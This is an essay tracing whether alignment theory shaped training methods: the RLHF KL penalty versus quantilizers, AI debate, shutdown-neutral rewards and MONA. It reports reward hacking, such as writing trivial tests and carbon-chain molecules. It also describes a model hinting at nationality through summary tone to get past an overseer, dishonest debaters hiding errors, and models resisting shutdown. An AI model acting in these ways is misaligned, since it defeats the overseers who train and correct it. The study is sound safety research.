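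In this account, the first version was a sensible trick. The team then connected it to a theory and derived the other two versions from that theory. All three nearly eliminated the repeated notes. Listeners liked the trick and one of the theoretical versions about equally, and preferred both to the third, so the mathematical correction had not yet shown a clear benefit.

The team's research paper, *Sequence Tutor* (2016), gives a slightly different account. Its 2017 conference version has "KL-control" in the subtitle and says that the team derived all three methods from a connection with that theory. KL control is the part of stochastic optimal control in which a controller is penalized, as measured by KL divergence, for changing how a system would behave by itself. Emanuel Todorov had worked on it a decade earlier, and the paper cites him. Perhaps Jaques began her blog post with the simplest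 version only because it was easiest to explain. But if her post follows the order of events, the paper is wrong to credit the theory with that version.

The team's reasons were practical. They wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs, preserve the variety of its output, and allow for the fact that their rules described good music incompletely. Incomplete rules were also a problem when they used the method to design drug molecules. In a March 2023 interview on the podcast Talk RL, Jaques said that a model trained only to make molecules easy to synthesise would produce long chains of carbon, which are useless as drugs. She was speaking more than six years later, when ChatGPT had made the technique famous, but the paper supports her memory. It reports that the model could exploit its reward by writing strings of carbon atoms, an example of Goodhart's law that the team found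 without help from alignment theorists.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought the KL penalty into RLHF in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper from OpenAI's first completed project applying human feedback to language models. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise articles, and wrote that they used a KL constraint "Following Jaques et al.", citing *Sequence Tutor* and a 2019 paper by Jaques on dialogue. They also gave their own reasons for it. The penalty encourages variety, as an entropy bonus does, and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the story task, it was also part of what counted as success, because people judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they left it out, the model produced strings such as "easily easily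 easily".

It is therefore unusually clear how the penalty came about. A theory from control engineering helped to shape Jaques's versions, and OpenAI took the penalty from her. But the penalty probably didn't depend heavily on that theory. Jaques's first version needed only a frozen copy of the model and a logarithm. In 2017 Romain Paulus and colleagues trained a network to write summaries and used another method to keep the text readable, mixing the reward with ordinary training on human summaries. Reinforcement learning researchers had also used KL divergence for years to stop a policy from changing too much in a single step. Without the theory, someone would soon have found a way to keep language models from drifting into nonsense, though perhaps with a different formula.

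### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would pursue that goal even if it caused a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades that ordinary people make. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what people would do. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to maximising.

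The design comes with a guarantee. A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. Suppose each action has some hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying every probability by at most 1/q can multiply the average cost by at most 1/q, so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base.

A quantilizer limits the expected hidden cost even if nobody knows what that cost is. If one ordinary trading plan in a million would crash the market at a cost of $1 trillion, imitating ordinary plans has an expected cost of $1 million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most $100 million.

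Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the highest-scoring policy if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, as *When to use quantilization* explains. To score highest under this limit, an agent raises the probability of the best action as far as allowed, then does the same for the second best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one.

Like quantilization, RLHF starts from a distribution that people consider reasonably safe and improves on it by a limited amount. Some people in the alignment community have called the KL penalty a more elegant form of quantilization, which the field adopted by accident because its models produced rubbish without it. Listing the KL penalty among the practical achievements of quantilizer research would be post hoc rationalization, but these people are not rationalizing, since they deny that the theory had any influence.

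MIRI announced Taylor's paper a year before Jaques described her method, so influence was possible. But neither *Sequence Tutor* nor the paper by Ziegler and colleagues cites Taylor. In most machine-learning papers, a missing reference to alignment theory would be weak evidence against influence. It is stronger evidence in Ziegler's case, because the co-authors included Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, and the paper cites three proposals from the alignment literature for supervising advanced systems. A team willing to cite that literature had no obvious reason to leave out quantilizers if it had drawn on them.

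### Looking for the quantilizer's feature

The theory could have influenced the team even though they didn't cite it, so the design is worth examining too. Taylor's theory calls for a cap on how much more likely any single action can become. The KL penalty instead limits an average across actions, which can stay low even when one action becomes far more likely.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it might choose 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, so its KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base takes a disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000.

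Compare a policy that may do anything within the same 4.6 nats. Suppose it raises the disastrous action's probability from one in a million to x and scales everything else down evenly. Its KL divergence is

x ln(x/0.000001) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.999999).

At x = 0.38, the first part is about 4.9 and the second is about −0.3, for a total of about 4.6. The policy can therefore take the disastrous action 38% of the time and stay within its budget. In the stock market example, its expected cost would be about $380 billion, compared with the quantilizer's $100 million.

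The gap remains at the budgets Ziegler and colleagues used for their story tasks, which were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 for cheerful ones.

| KL budget | Matching q | One-in-a-million event under the quantilizer | Same event under a KL limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 nats | 1/100 | at most 0.01% | up to 38% |
| 6 nats | 1/403 | at most 0.04% | up to 48% |
| 10 nats | 1/22,026 | at most 2.2% | up to 76% |

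RLHF would move the policy this far only if the reward model scored the rare answer too high. If all other answers score the same, the formula for the best policy gives the rare answer a probability of 38% when its score exceeds theirs by about 13.3β. With β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for one of their summarization tasks, an error of 1.3 points would be enough.

An accident at OpenAI shows how little a limit of this kind guarantees about harm. A programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. The team had told its human judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write only such text, whatever the opening of the story, and the text was coherent. A quantilizer with a budget of 10 nats might not have prevented this either, since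 its cap allows any kind of output that the base model produces more than once in 22,026 times to become certain. The accident is consistent with the team's stated purposes, which included coherence but not a bound on unknown harms.

The citations and the design therefore both suggest that the KL penalty did not come from work on quantilizers. An engineer who had started from Taylor's quantilizer theorem would have had good reason to cap the probability ratio, but the team did not cap it.

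### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the KL penalty differently. They describe its motivation as "not widely understood", although Ziegler and colleagues had listed several purposes three years earlier. Korbak and his co-authors argue that training on reward alone would be a mistake even if the reward were perfect. If one text scores higher than all others, the best policy produces that text every time. They call this distribution collapse, and cite researchers who had seen milder forms of it in translation, dialogue and computer code.

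The explanation starts from the formula for the best policy, π*. In Bayesian statistics, one multiplies a prior distribution by a number that expresses how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior. The formula for π* has the same form, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the multiplier, and the trained model as the posterior.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives r = β(log π* − log π₀ + log Z). Putting this into the RLHF objective makes the log π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

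−β D(π‖π*) + β log Z.

Training cannot change Z, so maximising the objective means minimising the KL divergence between the model and the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference and use it when they cannot compute a posterior exactly.

Korbak and colleagues write that this picture explains where the penalty "comes from". This is mathematically correct, since anyone who wants to approximate this posterior will arrive at the penalty. A hurried reader could mistake it for an account of the penalty's history. But they present the paper as a new perspective on a recipe already in wide use, and they credit earlier researchers with the objective, so this is an honest later explanation. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), repeats the argument in much the same terms.

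The Bayesian reading also supports alternatives to the KL penalty used in RLHF. KL divergence is not symmetrical, and a method called generative distributional control measures it in the opposite direction, from the posterior to the model. Korbak and colleagues report that this method works about as well. They argue that the KL term deserves the credit for RLHF's success, because reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while minimising KL divergence works even without reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable argument about why RLHF works, but someone who started from Bayesian inference in 2016 could have built either version.

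The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty is partly older than the penalty itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the equivalence was already known to researchers who treat control as a kind of inference. Jaques's team cited a 2012 paper with that idea in its title. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published the formula for the best policy and used it to estimate how far their models fell short of the optimum. So an idea close to the Bayesian reading was among the sources of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues later added the argument about language models, in particular that a base model is a prior worth preserving.

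The paper acknowledges that its account offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also acknowledges that the account does not explain a pattern Anthropic researchers had found, in which the reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

One can get part of the way to an explanation with a simple assumption. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula for π* shifts the whole curve up by σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then

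σ√(2 × KL),

which is the pattern Anthropic reported. This looks like a success for the theory, but it is exactly what Hitchcock and Sober warned about. The bell curve is attractive here because it gives the right answer, and other curves would give other answers. The calculation also compares finished models trained with different values of β, while Anthropic measured single models as they trained. It would count for more if someone used it to predict the curve for a new reward model before training began.

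Other people have found more justifications. One commenter on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, valued the penalty as protection against Goodhart's law when human feedback is poor. Another view in the comments was that, for someone who wants a model to predict the world, the penalty makes it possible to treat feedback as selecting a particular condition for the model to predict under. Dropout attracted a similar variety of explanations.

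### What theory has suggested since

The KL penalty has also given theorists something precise to improve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare, weakening the penalty lets the best policy become as useful as one likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model.

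A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model writes a worthless text that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points once in every 100 million texts. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 100 points of false reward at a KL divergence of about 0.13 nats. Suppose the base model also writes a worthless text that is overrated by a million points once in a trillion texts. A policy that writes this one 0.1% of the time gains 1,000 points at only about 0.02 nats. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, ever larger errors can keep giving more false reward at a lower KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would gain almost nothing from either text, because it could write them at most 100 times as often as the base model does.

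The difference between a quantilizer and a KL penalty therefore matters most when reward errors are heavy-tailed. When Kwa and colleagues measured actual reward models, however, they found errors consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward might be different. Their theory explains why a penalty that engineers chose for other reasons has not failed in this way. It also means people can check the tails of a new reward's errors before relying on the penalty.

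*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, goes on to propose a different penalty. They suppose that the proxy, the reward used in training, has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the situations and actions that come up under the base policy. Reward hacking means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They prove that, with both rewards measured in standard deviations,

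true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between two distributions. It is the average ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones, minus one, without taking a logarithm first. If ρ = 0.6 and a policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations at a χ² of 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6, or about 0.17 standard deviations.

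In the stock market example, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the policy that causes a crash 38% of the time have the same KL divergence from the base, but their χ² divergences are 99 and roughly 145,000. A χ² penalty is therefore much closer to Taylor's cap than the KL penalty is, although Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at it in a different way.

This penalty has features that ordinary engineering would not suggest, namely the square root, the χ² and a formula for the penalty's strength. Another part of the design is older than the theorem. The penalty compares how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action, instead of comparing only what they do in each situation. The first version of the paper, titled *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, already proposed this comparison, and the definition based on correlation came later. The team derived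 the χ² penalty from that definition, but used the definition to justify a comparison they had already proposed. Someone who read only the latest version might think that the whole method followed from the definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since built on the team's framework.

A third alternative came from asking what a fair model should do when people disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the model should give A 60% of the time. The KL penalty generally prevents this. If the base model gives A only 10% of the time, the best policy gives it about 14% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at a very low β. The paper turns the matching requirement into a differential equation and solves it to derive a replacement for the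 penalty. The new term adds the negative logarithm of the model's own probability to the reward, which makes the best policy proportional to exp(r) and gives the 60–40 split exactly. The derivation is new, but the term has the form of an entropy bonus, an old device in reinforcement learning. On two language models, a version adapted for natural text came 29% to 41% closer to human preferences than standard RLHF, by the paper's own measure.

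The most widely used descendant is probably direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. The unknown Z cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can train the policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. An engineer would be very unlikely to guess DPO's training objective without that formula. The method plainly came from theory, but from the mathematics of KL control, and it does not need the claim that the result is a Bayesian posterior.

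### When engineers left the penalty out

Since 2025, some developers have trained reasoning models without any KL penalty. These models learn largely from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a math answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that this kind of training also uses regularization but has different best practices.

Developers gave several reasons for dropping the KL penalty. The team behind DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, said that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so keeping it close to that point made no sense. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in the same month that a rule-based checker removes the worry that a reward model is valid only near the base model's text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed to hold a second copy of the model. *Ignore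 the KL Penalty!* (2025) reports a milder finding, that training on addition worked better with the penalty weakened wherever the original model was unsure, because the model could explore more.

These decisions fit some explanations of the penalty better than others. If the penalty is meant to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says, then a trustworthy checker makes the penalty unnecessary. In the formula from Laidlaw and colleagues, the penalty likewise shrinks to zero as the correlation with the true reward approaches one. Preventing distribution collapse would be a reason to keep the penalty even with a perfect reward, but Korbak and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that for some tasks people may want only the single best answer. A sum with one correct result is such a task.

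Someone who thought of the KL penalty as a quantilizer would have been much more reluctant to drop it. A quantilizer is meant to limit harms that nobody scored, and a checker that confirms an answer doesn't assess what else the model did to get it. The developers seem to have treated the penalty as a tool for a particular job and dropped it when the job changed.

This is only modest evidence about the penalty's origin, because the people who dropped it in 2025 were not the people who introduced it in 2016 and 2019. They also kept other limits on how far the policy could move. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that PPO, the algorithm most often used for RLHF, already limits how far the policy moves at each step. It adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In one set of experiments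 it describes, adding the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward. If that holds generally, engineers never depended on the penalty as much as its many justifications suggest.

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks how much of current models' good behaviour comes from staying near a base model that was already fairly safe. Engineers who added the KL penalty to keep text readable have no reason of their own to answer this question before removing it. Someone who takes Taylor's theorem seriously has a reason to, and could train the same model with a KL penalty, with a cap on probability ratios, and with neither, then count how often each version does something harmful that the checker does not score.

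## Methods whose design was worked out from a theory

The KL penalty came into use in language models without help from alignment theory. Some other methods began as theory, and their inventors published the argument before or alongside the first experiments. The clearest examples are debate between AI systems and a reward that trains agents not to resist shutdown. A third method, MONA, has more mixed origins.

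### Debate before a limited judge

RLHF works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. People can recognise a backflip even if they can't do one, but they may miss a subtle mistake in a long proof. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training would push both systems towards honesty.

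Irving and colleagues thought a weak judge might be enough because of an idea from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time if it is given the right evidence. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. They compare P to training a model on correct answers, and NP to training it on a person's ratings.

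Now suppose that Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge H decides who is right about the question q. Alice can be sure of winning if some statement of hers survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Some problems of this form are believed to lie outside NP, and each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

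For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. She must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Bob identifies a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test that number, instead of testing a million. Alice would have done better to give the right total, because Bob would have had no error to point out.

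Irving and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the right answer wins if both players play perfectly. They call this only an analogy. A human judge is not an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and no trained model plays perfectly.

### What complexity theory contributed to debate

The mathematics behind debate was available long before the method. Ashok Chandra and two colleagues studied essentially the same question in 1981, in different terms, and the proof in "AI safety via debate" (2018) takes two sentences and cites a textbook.

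Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Amplification was Christiano's proposal for answering a hard question by having a person split it into easier ones, which copies of the model then answer. PSPACE has two standard descriptions. One uses games between opponents, which matches debate, and the other uses recursion, where a procedure calls itself on smaller problems, which matches amplification. Irving and colleagues don't say that these descriptions led them from amplification to debate, though that is plausible. They also mention courtrooms and programs that learned Go by playing against themselves, either of which could have suggested the idea.

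The rules of the debate game are better evidence of theory's influence. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, whereas a team in a debating competition loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. A debater who switches to a new argument also concedes the old one. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural in human discussion. They need these rules because a short debate can stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments only if it follows a single branch. An engineer copying a courtroom would probably have let both sides present all their evidence.

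Their first experiment used handwritten digits instead of language. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing the pixels, the judge favoured the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time, which fits the theory, since a short debate can't rule out every answer the liar might switch to. The team chose other details for convenience, such as using untrained search programs as the players.

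### Lies that nobody can locate

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and this turned out to matter. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what she called the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one.

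Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But the rules require him to say which one, and nobody knows a fast way to find out.

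Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras first dealt with this in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 preprint. They dropped the recursion and required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. But a system defending a large piece of software would have to document every part of it in advance, instead of explaining only the line its opponent disputes.

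Two years later the same three researchers restored the recursion by changing what Bob does. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob assigns each of Alice's subclaims a probability of being true instead of having to find the lie. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the prime example, Bob could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance, which means expecting one of them to be false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't expect to gain by challenging any of his numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities with not much more computation than Alice uses.

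Bob's new role makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose her argument is correct but depends on 100 subclaims all being true. If Bob gives each a 99% chance and treats them as independent, his estimates give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she can find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't need this condition.

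The problem here came from an experiment and the design came from theory, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The design is also very different from what an engineer would try first. Alice chooses which claim is attacked and Bob only estimates, whereas most people would expect the opponent in a debate to make that choice.

According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier version defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. As with batch normalization, the method still came from the theory, even though the theory contained a mistake.

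Theorists have since asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling that length would add only a fixed number of bits.

### Debates between language models

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for opposite answers. Other language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year. Judges did better with debate than when they heard a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer.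 But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had read something the judge had not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this line of work as showing "some positive signs".

These experiments met very few of the theorem's conditions. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, whereas in the 2018 game debaters choose their own and may agree. The debates lasted a few rounds and did not systematically narrow down to one checkable step. Nobody had trained the models to play almost perfectly. In Khan's experiment, the judge was limited mainly by not having a text rather than by a lack of computing power, though Irving and colleagues had recommended this substitution for early tests. The experiments kept only a contest that one side must lose, in front of a judge who knows less than the debaters.

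The results therefore support the informal hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but they hardly test the theorem, and someone could have designed the same experiments without knowing about PSPACE. Richard Ngo's complaint that the theory of scalable oversight diverged from the engineering seems fair for the debates run so far. The complaint doesn't apply to the prover-estimator protocol, in which nearly every rule comes from the mathematics, but the case for that protocol is still mainly mathematical.

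### Preferences only between runs of the same length

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI studied this problem formally in 2015. They and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions often have a reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

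In his 2024 essay *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley explains that he used such a theorem to find his solution. If complete preferences lead to trouble, one can try to train an agent with incomplete preferences. He proposed that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

Suppose an agent can produce a report scoring 3 or 5 if it shuts down after one hour, or a report scoring 7 or 9 if it shuts down after two. It should always choose 5 over 3 and 9 over 7, but choose at random between either one-hour report and either two-hour report. No assignment of values to the reports can describe these choices. If the agent chose randomly between the one-hour 5 and the two-hour 9 because it valued them equally, it would have to value the two-hour 9 more than the one-hour 3, but it chooses randomly between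 those two as well.

This doesn't mean that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In the real world, some of its available actions would change the probability of an early or late shutdown, and resisting usually means giving something up. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, compare an agent that makes this sacrifice to a person who decides to settle a question by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to teach capable agents not to waste effort like this. They call an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to change when it will be shut down.

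### A reward for varying the length

To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues place it in the same small environment many times, in a way that prevents it from telling one run from another. The agent moves around a grid and collects coins. It can also press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward for collecting a coin of value c during run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so perfect runs of any length start out with the same reward.

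With two runs, two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything it can gets a reward of 0.9^0, or 1, in the first run. In the second run, its reward is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, if the length is the same (N = 1), and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.054, if the length is different (N = 0). Repeating a length therefore gives a total of 1.949, and changing it gives 2.054.

Alternating between lengths would earn the agent more reward, but it can't tell which run it is in, so it can at most choose the length at random. An agent that always picks the long run averages 1.949, one that picks it 90% of the time averages about 1.968, and one that picks it half the time averages about 2.001, the maximum. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in general, any policy with the highest expected reward chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

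This reward would baffle someone who didn't know the theory. It trains the agent to press the button half the time, and a perfectly executed task earns less just because the agent took as long as it did before. An engineer who didn't want an agent to delay its shutdown would penalise it for pressing the button. Thornley and colleagues don't want an agent that never presses the button, because such an agent would prefer early shutdown and might misbehave to bring it about.

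The theory determines which behaviour to train for more than it determines the formula used to train it. Thornley and colleagues mention other ways to train for the same behaviour, such as penalising the KL divergence from a policy that chooses at random. They also had to choose the learning rate, the number of runs in a series and the value of λ. The theory did restrict their choice of algorithm, because standard methods that estimate the value of each action can't learn to choose at random.

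The dates leave little doubt that the proposal came before the experiments. Thornley's essay had already proposed giving an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and the paper with the first experiments followed in June 2024. The argument that this reward would make agents safe has since changed. The essay relied on "Timestep Dominance", while Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proved that same-length preferences, together with other conditions, lead to a form of neutrality. The reward came from the idea of incomplete preferences, but this proof was a later justification for it.

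### How well the shutdown training works

In the first experiments, agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the delay button almost every time, because a longer run let them reach a more valuable coin. Thornley and colleagues scored how evenly each agent chose between the two run lengths, with 1 meaning a fifty-fifty split. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99, while those with the ordinary reward scored 0.20. The new-reward agents collected 90% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary-reward agents.

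Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later noticed that the order of the options had influenced some of the language models' answers, so they reran those experiments with larger models and reported the new results in October 2026. They trained four open models on written scenarios in which the model chose when to be shut down and how good its work would be.

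They then gave the models a different kind of choice. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It can put effort into raising the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work will then score only 1 if the shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. The average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its average score will make the effort. A neutral model will not, because its work would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

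The October update of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that Qwen3-14B paid in 87% of its answers after ordinary training and in 68% after training with the new reward. For the other three models, the new reward lowered that rate by 5 to 20 percentage points. When paying would raise the average score only slightly, the reductions were 17 to 27 points, and two of the models paid less than half the time. General randomness can't explain those two results, since it would push the rates towards 50% but not below it.

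This is evidence for the theory, because the models had trained only on choices between fixed lengths and changed their behaviour in a kind of choice they had not seen. But the effect is far smaller than it would be in the theory's ideal agent, which would never pay. On the main test, all four models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. They also did not choose perfectly evenly between lengths, and nobody knows how well they satisfy the theory's other conditions.

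### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent agents from learning plans that earn a high reward in ways people wouldn't want and can't detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for later rewards, so the agent can learn to set up a trick several steps in advance. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, which an overseer adds to based on how useful the action looks for the future.

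In one experiment with MONA, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program then earns 0.6 for passing them, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and the program earns 1.0. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.8, and teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.9 and 0.8 at the first step, and teaches it to write thorough ones. These figures are made up, but the real models behaved this way. The model with ordinary training earned more reward but wrote worse programs, as measured by high-quality tests it had not seen.

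In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The team arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. It did not learn to do this with MONA. In one run the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results hardly changed. The short horizon was therefore the main reason the model didn't learn to hint in this experiment, and the overseer's approval contributed very little.

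Farquhar and colleagues also use a diagram of which quantities affect which to prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an agent with ordinary training does. They call the proof straightforward once one has the diagram. The theorem gives a precise reason why the method should work, but there is no sign that proving it led them to the method.

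The alignment theory that the MONA paper credits is Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents". The paper describes this proposal as one that "sets out a similar conceptual target" to its own approval reward, which it formalises and makes testable. That is a weaker claim than saying the work started from Christiano's proposal. Rohin Shah and Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote the paper, had previously worked together on goal misgeneralization, so the team certainly knew the alignment literature. The paper also cites a dissenting argument from that literature, in which Ngo (2020) questions the value of short-sighted training.

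Much of the procedure had also been used before, for reasons unrelated to the theory. TAMER, the Tetris program trained on human scores, already chose its moves without planning ahead. Other researchers had used short horizons to reduce overfitting, or combined them with estimates of later rewards to speed up learning. Farquhar and colleagues describe this last approach as formally similar to theirs.

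MONA's most distinctive feature is that the overseer must not base approval on what actually happens after an action. Engineers who give feedback on individual steps often do use outcomes, since trying a step and seeing what happens is an easy way to judge it. When the team let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hints about nationality came back. An engineer who wanted only a better score would have little reason to ignore outcomes. The restriction makes sense for someone who expects an agent to find plans that look good by every available measure but aren't. That worry and the restriction probably came from alignment theory, while most of the algorithm came from reinforcement learning.

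### Whether it matters that few people use them

No large developer is known to use any of these three methods to train its products. A sceptic could object that engineers have little reason to adopt a design with theory-specific features, so a search for such features would mostly find methods that only theorists care about.

The search does have this bias. If engineers removed the odd features from nine out of every ten theoretical designs they adopted, a historian who looked for those features would recognise only one in ten. But this bias is a reason to think theory has contributed more to widely used methods than their designs reveal. Besides, engineers have readily adopted some methods with strange-looking formulas. AdaBoost and direct preference optimization both came from mathematics, and both spread because they were useful and easy to run.

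Whether a theory led to a method doesn't depend on whether anyone later uses the method. Adoption depends on other things, including the method's drawbacks and whether anyone has the problem yet. Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with MONA, because it gives up some performance to avoid a danger that they consider limited for now. They think developers should first try to monitor their systems better. Companies' decision not to use MONA is therefore almost no evidence of where it came from.

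The sceptic has a stronger case about what theory has delivered, because neither debate nor the shutdown reward proves that alignment theory has produced methods practitioners use. The sceptic can also reasonably ask how long "not needed yet" will remain a good explanation. Several recent experiments have found leading models resisting shutdown in artificial settings, although Cullen and colleagues think today's agents are too weak to pose an immediate threat.

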